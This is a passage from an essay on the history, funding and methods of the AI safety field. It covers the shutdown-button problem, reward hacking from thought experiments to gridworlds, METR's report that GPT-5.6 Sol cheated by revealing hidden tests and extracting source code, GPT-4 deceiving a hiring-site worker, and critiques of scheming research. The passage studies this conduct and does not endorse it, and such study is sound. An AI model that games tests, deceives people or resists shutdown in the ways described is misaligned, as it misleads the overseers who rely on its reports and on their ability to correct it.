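The investor Marc Andreessen makes a harsher objection. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs it, claims about AI destroying humanity offer no testable hypothesis and are religious speculation, not science. This criticism was stronger when there was nothing to test. Researchers have since seen AI systems mislead their testers and get around restrictions, behavior that earlier writers could only imagine. At least part of the argument that AI could destroy humanity can therefore be tested by experiment.

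The rest is still conditional. A typical argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has four steps: developers build systems far more capable than people, some of these systems pursue aims that nobody intended, people fail to correct them in time, and the result is extinction or something as bad. Suppose each step has a probability of one half, given the steps before it. These numbers are invented, like those about ageing. The whole sequence then has a probability of one in sixteen, or about 6%. If experiments proved that such systems would pursue unintended aims, the figure would double to about 12%, but the other three steps would still be hypothetical.

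Experiments on current systems can show that those systems sometimes pursue unintended aims, but they cannot prove that far more capable systems would do so despite their developers' efforts. Good's intelligence explosion also remains a hypothesis. A writer who goes straight from a deceptive chatbot to human extinction still foreshortens the conditional by treating these possibilities as established facts.

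Nordmann's claim about unintelligible questions is less persuasive here, because we understand what it would mean for everyone to die even if we can't imagine how a superintelligent machine would see the world.

The complaint about scarce attention reappears as what *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the Distraction Argument. *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (2023), for instance, argues that worries about superintelligence extend concerns that people can already observe in how companies make and use AI, and that researchers should study those instead. Researchers don't always have to choose between the two, because an experiment that tests whether a current chatbot deceives its users addresses a present problem, whatever the results suggest about later machines. The case for giving attention to research that concerns only far more capable systems still depends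 on how likely the risks are and how much is at stake.

Nordmann also proposed that ethicists could recognise a reasonable extrapolation, without judging the imagined future itself, by checking whether someone is already funding research based on it. Highly capable AI easily meets this test, because companies are spending heavily to build it. He would want ethicists to question those companies' plans and promises before debating the machines' distant effects. His and Rip's warning about promoters also applies, since a company may benefit when people describe its future products as powerful enough to be dangerous. Safety researchers who rely on such a company's forecasts therefore need an independent way to check them.

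## The people, organizations and money behind AI safety

AI safety now has company teams, nonprofit organisations, university centres and government institutes. For roughly its first fifty years, it had only a few eminent scientists who published a warning and went back to other work.

### Warnings without an organisation

Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that the catastrophe of machines' dominance would come nearer as they became more efficient and worked at "a higher and higher psychological level". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his essay as an early source of the idea that the danger lies in the machines themselves, regardless of how people use them. Good argued in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make,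 provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Much of alignment research is an attempt to meet that condition.

In the 1950s John von Neumann used the word "singularity" for a point at which technological progress becomes too fast to understand. The writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word in a 1993 essay that mentioned human extinction as a possible result. Ray Kurzweil expected the singularity in 2045 and looked forward to it. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it, and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues call this scepticism reasonable, since nobody then had a formal theory or any observations to support such claims. Rees later co-edited the 2023 book in which their history appears, which suggests that he came to take the subject more seriously.

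All this fits Mullins's normal stage. Some of these writers read one another (Vinge drew heavily on Good), but nobody coordinated the work or trained students to continue it.

### The first institute, the forums and Oxford

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build advanced AI. He thought that people could control a superintelligent machine if they made it "Friendly", meaning benevolent and on the whole beneficial to humanity. In 2004 he proposed that such a machine should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, wherever our wishes agreed. He left open how much agreement this required. The institute later gave up building advanced AI and turned to making it safe, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when. It eventually became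 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation that interviewed Frickel.

Yudkowsky also recruited people through his writing. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers say his essays and his very long Harry Potter fan fiction helped bring them into the field. Online forums, above all LessWrong, let readers argue about current ideas with people they had never met. In Mullins's network stage, researchers talk regularly in twos and threes. A forum let hundreds of people talk regularly without a department or a travel budget, and its users gradually settled on a common vocabulary.

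Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005, gave AI safety a home in an established discipline, philosophy, which Yudkowsky's institute could not do. Philosophers could publish thought experiments, and Bostrom's best-known one appeared in a 2003 philosophy paper. In it, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. It does this without malice, because people are made of useful material and might try to switch it off. If its makers ask for only a million paperclips, it may keep recounting them forever because it can never be quite certain it has made enough.

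The example combines two claims. The first, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, is that a machine can have almost any goal at any level of intelligence, so a very clever machine need not have wise or kind aims. The second, instrumental convergence, which Bostrom developed from work by Stephen Omohundro, is that whatever a machine's final goal, it will probably do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires resources.

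Nate Soares and colleagues stated the second claim more precisely in 2015. Suppose designers give a system a shutdown button and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is. The designers must then choose a number for being shut down.

- If shutdown scores lower than carrying on, the system has a reason to stop people pressing the button.
- If shutdown scores higher, the system has a reason to behave so badly that people press it.
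- If the designers make the system indifferent between the two, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes wrong.

None of these is what the designers wanted. The result is modest, but a student can check it and try to find a way round it, which nobody could do with a prediction about 2045. Mullins thought that a network needed a breakthrough or an agreed programme before it could become a cluster, and problems like this one gave AI safety a programme. That programme appealed only to people who accepted that an advanced system would behave as if it were maximising a number. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously do this.

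The Oxford institute closed in April 2024. According to the institute, the philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring staff in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is mainly one side's version of an administrative dispute, and it is unclear whether the faculty objected to the research itself. The closure does show that a host discipline can withdraw the posts it has provided, even from an institute that donors are willing to support. By 2024, work on AI risk had spread to so many other places that it continued after the loss of one of its founding institutes, but the same decision ten years earlier might have done much more damage.

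### From Puerto Rico to national institutes

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico that *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes as a landmark. It brought AI researchers together with people who worried about AI, and led to an open letter. After another conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, several thousand AI researchers signed a list of principles. Both meetings promoted safe and beneficial AI, which was good framing because a computer scientist could support that aim without believing that machines were likely to kill everyone.

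In August 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Doctoral students in computer science could now work on alignment under an eminent supervisor. This looks like the start of Mullins's cluster stage, in which graduate students gather around a few senior people. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as still a "nascent research community" that held workshops at the large AI conferences but had no conference of its own.

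Meanwhile, companies had begun to hire people interested in alignment. In the early 2010s DeepMind offered them more money, research time and prestige than most universities could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that the company had room for research with no commercial application, but he thought this had probably changed. Jobs at companies depend on the companies' plans. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligent systems and promised it a fifth of its computing power over four years. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

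Governments came last, with Britain and the United States setting up AI safety institutes in 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Canada, Australia and others followed. These institutes gave AI safety official recognition from outside the field. In 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments may have wanted to distance themselves from talk of extinction, but the British institute still went on to set up one of the largest grant programmes for alignment.

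Burden and colleagues conclude that "a formalised academic discipline has coalesced", but they also write that only hundreds of people were working on AI existential safety in 2023, which is about the size Wray gave for a specialty. AI safety was not a discipline in Turner's sense, because it had no system of departments of its own. In 2023 it was probably a cluster becoming a specialty, with members at many institutions and some of its training in programmes that could not award degrees.

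### How the community recruits and trains

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how people enter the field and what holds it together. According to the abstract, they observed the community in four areas: forecasting, research, prize competitions, and web forums and career advice. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They say its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing influence on public debate.

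Ahmed describes the route into this community in Overthink's 2024 podcast *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Most of the recruits she and her colleagues found had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They had read a small set of books, such as *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and had often joined a student group. Many used 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that ranks problems by their importance, how much progress people can make on them, and how few others are working on them. Its job board listed posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government, so recruits could find paid work without going through a university careers service.

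Forums train people as well as attract them. Members publish research there without peer review, and others quickly respond and build on it. Newcomers can see which arguments experienced members accept and which they dismiss. Wundt's students learned in a similar way, by taking part in one another's experiments. But newcomers may pick up the community's mistakes along with its habits.

Forecasts make the work seem urgent. One method, biological anchors, estimates when it will be affordable to train a model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. According to Burden and colleagues, it gave a 50% chance that AI would transform society by 2055. A 20-year-old who believed that figure would have had a good reason to change careers. But the figure depends on comparing computer models with brains, which a beginner can't check.

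Prizes also reach people with no connection to the field. A donor describes a problem and pays for the best answers, so an unknown person can win attention without a post or a supervisor. But the donor also decides what counts as a good question.

The AI safety community trains newcomers, as Delbrück did with his summer course. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends two programmes, MATS and SPAR, that pair newcomers with a mentor for a first research project, and lists institutes that offer long fellowships or visits. Unlike Delbrück, who had too few students, MATS has far more applicants than places. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

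Ahmed is critical of the community, though she describes most of the people she interviewed as "very earnest". She makes two fair points. The first is that 80,000 Hours used to recommend AI safety partly because so few people worked on it, an argument that has weakened as money has arrived. The second is that the community's leading figures rarely have to explain what society would lose if they turned out to be wrong.

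Her claim that this is one coherent community is harder to assess because she and her colleagues began their search with recipients of grants from the Future Fund, a foundation closely tied to effective altruism. Those recipients are likely to share the foundation's ideas, and the method would tend to miss engineers who took up alignment because their employers needed it.

### Why machine-learning researchers joined

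For most of this period, machine learning researchers wanted little to do with AI safety. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

As with psychology, the ideas alone cannot explain when AI safety began to grow. The main arguments had been in print since 2014 at the latest, and most researchers who heard them were not persuaded. The field's founders would probably prefer the explanation that the arguments won people over, and this seems true of many early members, who say that Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writing convinced them.

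Prestige and money are another possible explanation. Frickel and Gross would expect the support of eminent people such as Russell to make a subject safer to join, and it probably did. Jobs at admired companies must have helped too. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made fun of the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out in detail how a neural network produces its answers, by writing, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Such incentives may well explain why a student picked one topic over another, but they don't explain why the whole subject became respectable, because somebody first had to think it worth funding.

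The third explanation is that alignment became useful. In 2020 GPT-3 could perform many tasks that earlier language models could not, but getting it to do them took skill. One remedy from alignment research was to have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind they preferred. A model that followed instructions was much easier to sell than one that merely continued a piece of text. Within a few years many researchers who had dismissed the alignment problem accepted it as a central technical problem, though a common view was that it had nothing to do with extinction.

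The explanation that researchers took up this work because it was useful fits the dates best. It also explains why most of the people who now work on training with human preferences, which has become standard practice, do not think of themselves as safety researchers. If arguments about extinction had drawn them in, we would expect them to have kept the label.

But the usefulness of its methods does not explain everyone's interest in the field. From about 2021 some established professors, including former sceptics, began to say that they were worried about human extinction, with no obvious commercial reason. Most of them had probably heard the arguments before, but they had not seen models work so well. So the field seems to have grown because a large group adopted its methods and a separate, smaller group came to share its concern about extinction. The evidence for this is mostly what participants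 remember, and people may misremember why they changed their minds, especially if the change now looks wise.

In Mullins's terms, language models gave the cluster the early success that molecular nanotechnology never had. Safety researchers could show newcomers a method that worked. They were also lucky that companies unconcerned with extinction had spent the money that made the method valuable.

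### Who pays

Before 2014 hardly anyone gave money for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had employed Muehlhauser to study field growth, then became the dominant donor. Its spending on technical research rose from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017 and $82 million in 2021, though $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The foundation also gave Russell's centre at Berkeley $5.6 million when it opened, and in 2019 it committed $55 million to start a centre for technology policy at Georgetown University.

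For a few months in 2022, AI safety seemed likely to gain a second donor of similar size, the Future Fund, which was part of the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Between February and August the fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety, and perhaps $32 million. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund dissolved, and some recipients had to return their grants. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had received $6.6 million from the fund in July. It also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and would have been in much more trouble without it.

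Governments have since started funding research. A 2026 online forum post that tried to add up the field's grants lists 79 entries up to June of that year, worth about $764 million.

| Kind of money | Total | Largest sources | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | $415 million | Open Philanthropy, $177 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $144 million | Leaves out many of Open Philanthropy's grants |
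| Government programmes | $339 million | UK AI Safety Institute, $159 million; ARIA, a British research agency, $74 million | Counts some announced budgets as if governments had spent them |
| Industry-backed fund | $9 million | AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Leaves out what companies spend on their own teams |

Governments have become major funders of AI safety in a very short time, but it is doubtful that they overtook philanthropy around 2023, as the compiler of the tally concluded. The tally lists $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, over the foundation's entire history. Transformer reports that the foundation has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024 alone. Some of that money may have gone to work the tally would not count, but the gap is large enough to put philanthropy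 ahead.

The same tally compares grants with numbers of papers. Interpretability had received only about $1 million in identifiable grants, so it appeared to have 37 times as many papers as its funding would predict. This is probably due more to the data than to interpretability itself. Companies do much of that research themselves, and outsiders cannot see how much those companies spend on safety, which might be more than everything in the table. The tally also doesn't show how an organisation divides a general grant among its projects, and the number of papers depends on which keywords the compiler searched for.

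Investors have also put a total of about $268 million into five start-ups that sell AI security or interpretability. They need a return on that money, so they favour products that companies will buy over research that everyone can use.

The Alignment Project, a British-led public programme, combines government, corporate and charitable money. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners have raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several charities and the Canadian and Australian governments are also partners.

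The programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The organisers shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, sent full proposals to expert reviewers, and chose 60. At most about one applicant in thirteen succeeded, so many more people wanted to do alignment research than the programme could pay for. Part of that demand was for grants in general, because researchers often reshape a project to suit the money available.

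The choice of recipients may matter more than the total. They include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's incentives and will apply the same methods to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a way to make training results more predictable. Wundt had a career to gain by changing subjects. These professors already have secure careers, so they can try alignment without giving anything up, but they may also drop it easily when the grant ends.

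### The case for building outside universities

Most of the organisations these donors support are not universities. Their founders had practical reasons to work outside universities, most obviously the need for computing power. Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can afford. A typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Not all safety research needs this much computing power or money, though, and Transformer reports that some company employees say they have little more access to models than academics do.

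The second reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. For someone who expects human-level AI within two years, a six-year doctorate makes little sense. But this argument depends on the forecast, and anyone who built a career on a forecast that proved too short would have been better off with the doctorate.

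Nonprofits can also give researchers more freedom than universities, which expect young scholars to satisfy a department, or companies, which have products to protect. Nonprofits such as Apollo and Redwood have no product whose reputation a bad result would damage. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get through it. He spoke anonymously and about one company, so we can't tell how typical this was.

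AI safety organisations have few donors. *Math for AI safety* names only four funders for newcomers to approach, one of them the British institute. An organisation that depends on a single foundation may, without being told to, be as careful about that foundation's opinions as a company researcher is about the legal department's. Transformer discloses that it also depends mainly on one foundation, Coefficient Giving. It has published an article criticising the field, which suggests that the foundation tolerates dissent, although a single article is weak evidence.

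Much of the field works in London, Berkeley and San Francisco, where researchers, funders and company employees are often friends, housemates or partners. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, was founded by a former employee of a leading AI company and has hired from such companies and from Coefficient Giving. People who know a company's systems are useful for testing them, but they may find it awkward to publish a harsh result about former colleagues' work. Alex Altair, who recently chose applicants for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This saves time, but if every group hires that way, a field can grow for years without hearing from anyone new.

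Critics say the results are already visible in the research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the preferences of grant-makers and Anthropic's leaders. Some researchers who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they do not read the established literature. Other critics compare studies of scheming by AI systems to research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it.

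*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study to raise a similar worry, that a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation may end up with only one way of thinking. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of deliberate attempts to break their methods. Outsiders could then check the work without first joining the community. These rules would help with experiments but would do less about the choice of questions, where friends and funders probably have the most influence.

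Defenders can reply that people in the field disagree widely. Burden and colleagues cite a survey in which prominent researchers differed considerably about which disasters were most likely. People in the field have also attacked its founding arguments. Drexler, who had moved on from assemblers to AI, argued that advanced AI might consist of many limited services rather than one powerful agent. Ben Garfinkel questioned instrumental convergence by comparing AI systems to aeroplanes. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one open, but we can't conclude that real aeroplanes have open windows, because engineers choose to keep them closed. Similarly, even if most possible AI systems would seek power, it doesn't follow that people are likely to build one that does. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked experts what mistakes the community had made,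 and told them to give their own views instead of deferring to others.

This evidence counters the claim that everyone in the field thinks alike, but not the claim that the field is closed. People in the field can disagree strongly about how AI might cause a catastrophe even if few of them doubt that it could, and those most likely to doubt it are the least likely to apply for jobs there.

A different reply is that universities would not have done better. They ignored the subject for decades, and Oxford let its best-known institute close. This is persuasive about the past, because in the 2000s the choice was often between an independent institute and none. It is less persuasive now that computer science departments have many students who want to work on safety and professors in other disciplines are applying for grants.

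Insularity also makes it harder for the field to win political support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may be able to get what it wants only by broadening its support. A small group of like-minded people can produce research quickly, but the restrictions many of them favour would need the support of voters and legislators, who have no reason to accept forum users' judgment of which arguments are good.

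## How AI safety turned arguments into experiments

Outsiders can check an experiment without first trusting the people who ran it. AI safety had almost no experiments at first because the machines it was about did not exist. Its researchers first argued about imaginary machines, then described them mathematically. Later they restated their worries as machine-learning problems, built toy worlds to study those problems, and finally tested large trained systems.

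Reward hacking has been through all of these steps. It occurs when a system scores well without doing the task, much as a pupil might by stealing the answer sheet before an exam.

### Thought experiments and formal models

Bostrom's paperclip machine is an early example of the problem. It does exactly what its makers asked and ruins everything they cared about, which Bostrom called perverse instantiation. Burden and colleagues give the example of a machine that solves world hunger by killing people when they become hungry. Omohundro similarly argued that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to protect itself.

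A reader can check whether such a conclusion follows from its premises, but not how likely a real machine is to behave as the conclusion describes. The arguments begin with a machine that already has a goal and pursues it extremely well. They leave out how engineers would give it the goal and what it would learn if they made mistakes. Nordmann's objection about foreshortened conditionals therefore applied to anyone who treated the conclusion as a forecast at this stage.

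Formal models, such as Soares and colleagues' model of a shutdown button, made the arguments' premises explicit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions an earlier model of reward hacking, the "delusion box", in which an agent can alter its own perceptions. Because its reward depends on what it perceives, the agent distorts its perceptions instead of changing the world.

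Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for every hour in which its camera sees no mess. It works a ten-hour shift, and cleaning the office takes four hours. If the robot cleans, it earns six points. If it covers its camera at the start, it earns ten, and the office stays dirty. Capping the reward at six points does not help, because both strategies then earn six and the robot still has no reason to clean.

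The designer cares about *u*(*s*), the value of the office's true state *s*, but the robot maximises the total of *r*(*o*), its reward for the observation *o*. The reward is a reliable guide to the office's value only as long as the robot cannot change *o* without changing *s*.

Like the reasoning about the shutdown problem, this reasoning is easy to check, but it assumes a perfect maximiser, so it cannot show whether a machine that learns by trial and error would ever discover the trick.

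### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei and Olah worked at Google Brain, and their co-authors included researchers at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of machine-learning systems. They thought that nobody needed superintelligent machines to discuss accidents productively, and that such extreme scenarios could lead to speculation that lacked precision. Their main character was a robot that cleans offices, and it could go wrong in five ways:

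- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it closes its eyes so that it sees no mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** it throws out someone's phone along with the sweet wrappers, because people have no time to check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor.

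Amodei and colleagues argued that many cases of reward hacking have general causes, which gave researchers more to study than individual designers' mistakes. A cleaning robot sees only part of the office, so its reward has to depend on incomplete information. A designer may also reward something that usually accompanies success, such as using a lot of bleach, and then find that the robot pours bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Finally, a physical device, such as a sensor or a chip, has to calculate the reward, and a capable enough system might tamper with it.

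They could also point to real cases. In one, engineers used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by a process like natural selection, to try to design a circuit that kept time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer.

Like the Puerto Rico conference, the cleaning robot could appeal to researchers who had no opinion about human extinction. Amodei and colleagues also suggested experiments for each problem, such as building simulated worlds in which delusion boxes arise naturally, which gave doctoral students somewhere to start. The same five problems evidently suited people with quite different worries. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which defines AI safety as the study of long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, calls Amodei and colleagues' work a "landmark paper" and uses its list to introduce the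 field.

The restatement did not explain how a problem like a dirty office could lead to a catastrophe. It may also have changed what people worked on. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. The number published each year had grown since 2016, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. They sorted the papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group was about noisy or unusual data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on whether people could correct a system or shut it down, which is much closer to Bostrom and Omohundro's fears. These proportions are uncertain because they searched for words such as "robust" and left out the online forums where alignment researchers publish much of their work.

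### Toy environments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. In some of them, the agent's reward differs from what the designers want, so researchers can compare the two. Standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed at the real task. This was to be expected, since the algorithms had no way to deal with a misleading reward.

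Two laboratories could now run the same algorithm in the same gridworld, compare results, and test whether a proposed remedy worked there. Writers on optics before Newton had lacked a common set of phenomena like this. But the designers of a gridworld put the loophole there themselves, so an agent that exploits it shows only that the algorithm will exploit a loophole that is easy to find. It doesn't show that ordinary tasks contain loopholes or that a system could find a well-hidden one.

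### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

By 2026 researchers no longer needed special tests to see reward hacking. In June METR (2026), the nonprofit that tests advanced models, reported on its attempt to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve writing and running software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

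The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

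METR then had to decide how to count the cheating. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. The table shows how the choice affects this example and the real case.

| A cheating attempt counts as | Invented 20-hour tasks | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
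| A failure | 3 of 10 solved, so the horizon is below 20 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 3 of 6 solved, so the horizon is about 20 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| A success | 7 of 10 solved, so the horizon is above 20 hours | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The top of the widest interval is more than five years. METR considers none of the figures robust. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder.

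Which figure is best depends on the question. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, as METR usually does. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so 11.3 hours may underestimate its ability. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a high score by any means, which is a different skill from programming but one a safety researcher might also want to know about.

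METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion, the most important one for safety, on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared, not on its own measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions in response, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

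Still, the report is good evidence that an advanced commercial model will hack a test that nobody designed to encourage hacking, though it does not show why. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. Cheating on a test also differs slightly from what Amodei and colleagues described, because the test score is not necessarily the reward used to train the model. The model may have learned in training that such tricks earn reward, but METR's test could not establish that.

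### How experiments make a risk tangible

Sociologists have begun to study these methods. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, analyses a selection of technical experiments and identifies four ways they make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible: behavioural signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests.

Examples from the history of reward hacking seem to fit each term. A behavioural signature is visible behaviour that researchers take as a sign of something hidden. For example, they might take stealing one answer as a sign of a general tendency to cheat. A gridworld is a microcosm, a small world with the same structure as a larger danger. The circuit that became a radio is an existence proof, because one case was enough to show that such a thing can happen. In a stress test, researchers put a system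 under unusual pressure to see whether it misbehaves.

All four replace something unobservable with something observable, and each needs a further argument to connect its results to the original worry. Results from a gridworld apply to a superintelligent machine only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and nobody can yet compare them.

The paper also maps who works with whom, and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. It describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, firms, nonprofits and governments trade expertise and resources. Gil Eyal, a sociologist at Columbia University, and Anna Thieser presented an earlier version in March 2025. According to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), they had analysed 168 job postings from 80,000 Hours and found that employers asked for people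 who were both rigorous academics and industrial innovators, and both independent thinkers and team players. They argued that these tensions were not a passing stage on the way to a profession with fixed boundaries.

If they are right, it is a mistake to expect AI safety to end up looking like physics. The job postings are only modest evidence for this, because employers in many settled professions also ask for contradictory qualities, and 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list. The experiments, however, suggest that the field is becoming somewhat more settled, since people who work for very different employers can now argue about the same results.

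### The comparison with ape language

The best-known criticism of these experiments came from inside the field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts to teach language to apes. Christopher Summerfield and eleven colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which also funds alignment research.

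In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee named Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar feats, and by 1978 many linguists and primatologists believed they were close to a breakthrough. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia, hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for chimpanzees in the wild.

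Then Terrace recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim to make the signs they hoped for. Nim's most famous "sentence", 16 signs long, was a string of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funders stopped supporting the whole line of research.

Summerfield and colleagues thought that much research on scheming repeated the mistakes of ape-language researchers, such as relying on anecdotes. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on a hiring website into solving a puzzle meant to keep out robots. Fewer people know that a researcher suggested using the website and operated the browser.

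Many studies also lacked a control condition, a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did so. This shows that models can withhold correct answers, but a model that simply follows instructions would do the same.

A third complaint was that researchers had not said what would count as scheming. They often gave a model conflicting aims inside an alarming story, then reported that it sometimes pursued the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better might be similarly inconsistent, without anyone considering it a threat to humanity.

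They also objected to words such as "pretend" and "understand". A model can play many parts, and like an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, it may be harmless outside the role.

All this rests on a distinction between capability, what a system can do, and propensity, what it tends to do without being told to. Many of the experiments established capability, but readers took them as evidence of propensity. The criticism is strongest here because the two call for different responses. A developer can give a capable but obedient system better instructions, but that may not work on a system inclined to disobey.

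### Replies to the criticism

Summerfield and colleagues made exceptions for better studies and listed the objections they expected. They conceded one, that apes' abilities stay much the same while AI models' abilities grow quickly. A researcher who spends a year adding every possible control may publish a careful result about a model nobody uses any more.

A researcher can run the same model thousands of times and alter a single word, whereas nobody could raise Nim again with one detail changed. Missing controls are therefore harder to excuse in AI research, but also much easier to add later.

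One example is sometimes enough. If a company claims that its model never deceives users, a single clear case refutes the claim without a control group. This is a good defence of tests designed to find failures, but one example doesn't show how common those failures are. Summerfield and colleagues use the analogy of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. We need to see more calls to tell whether the player is cheating or made a mistake.

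Summerfield and colleagues rightly reject another possible reply, that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the stakes are so high. This reply confuses deciding how likely a disaster is with deciding whether to take precautions against it. A government may reasonably take precautions against a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening without pretending that the chance is 50%. If it finds out that researchers have inflated their figures, it may stop listening to them.

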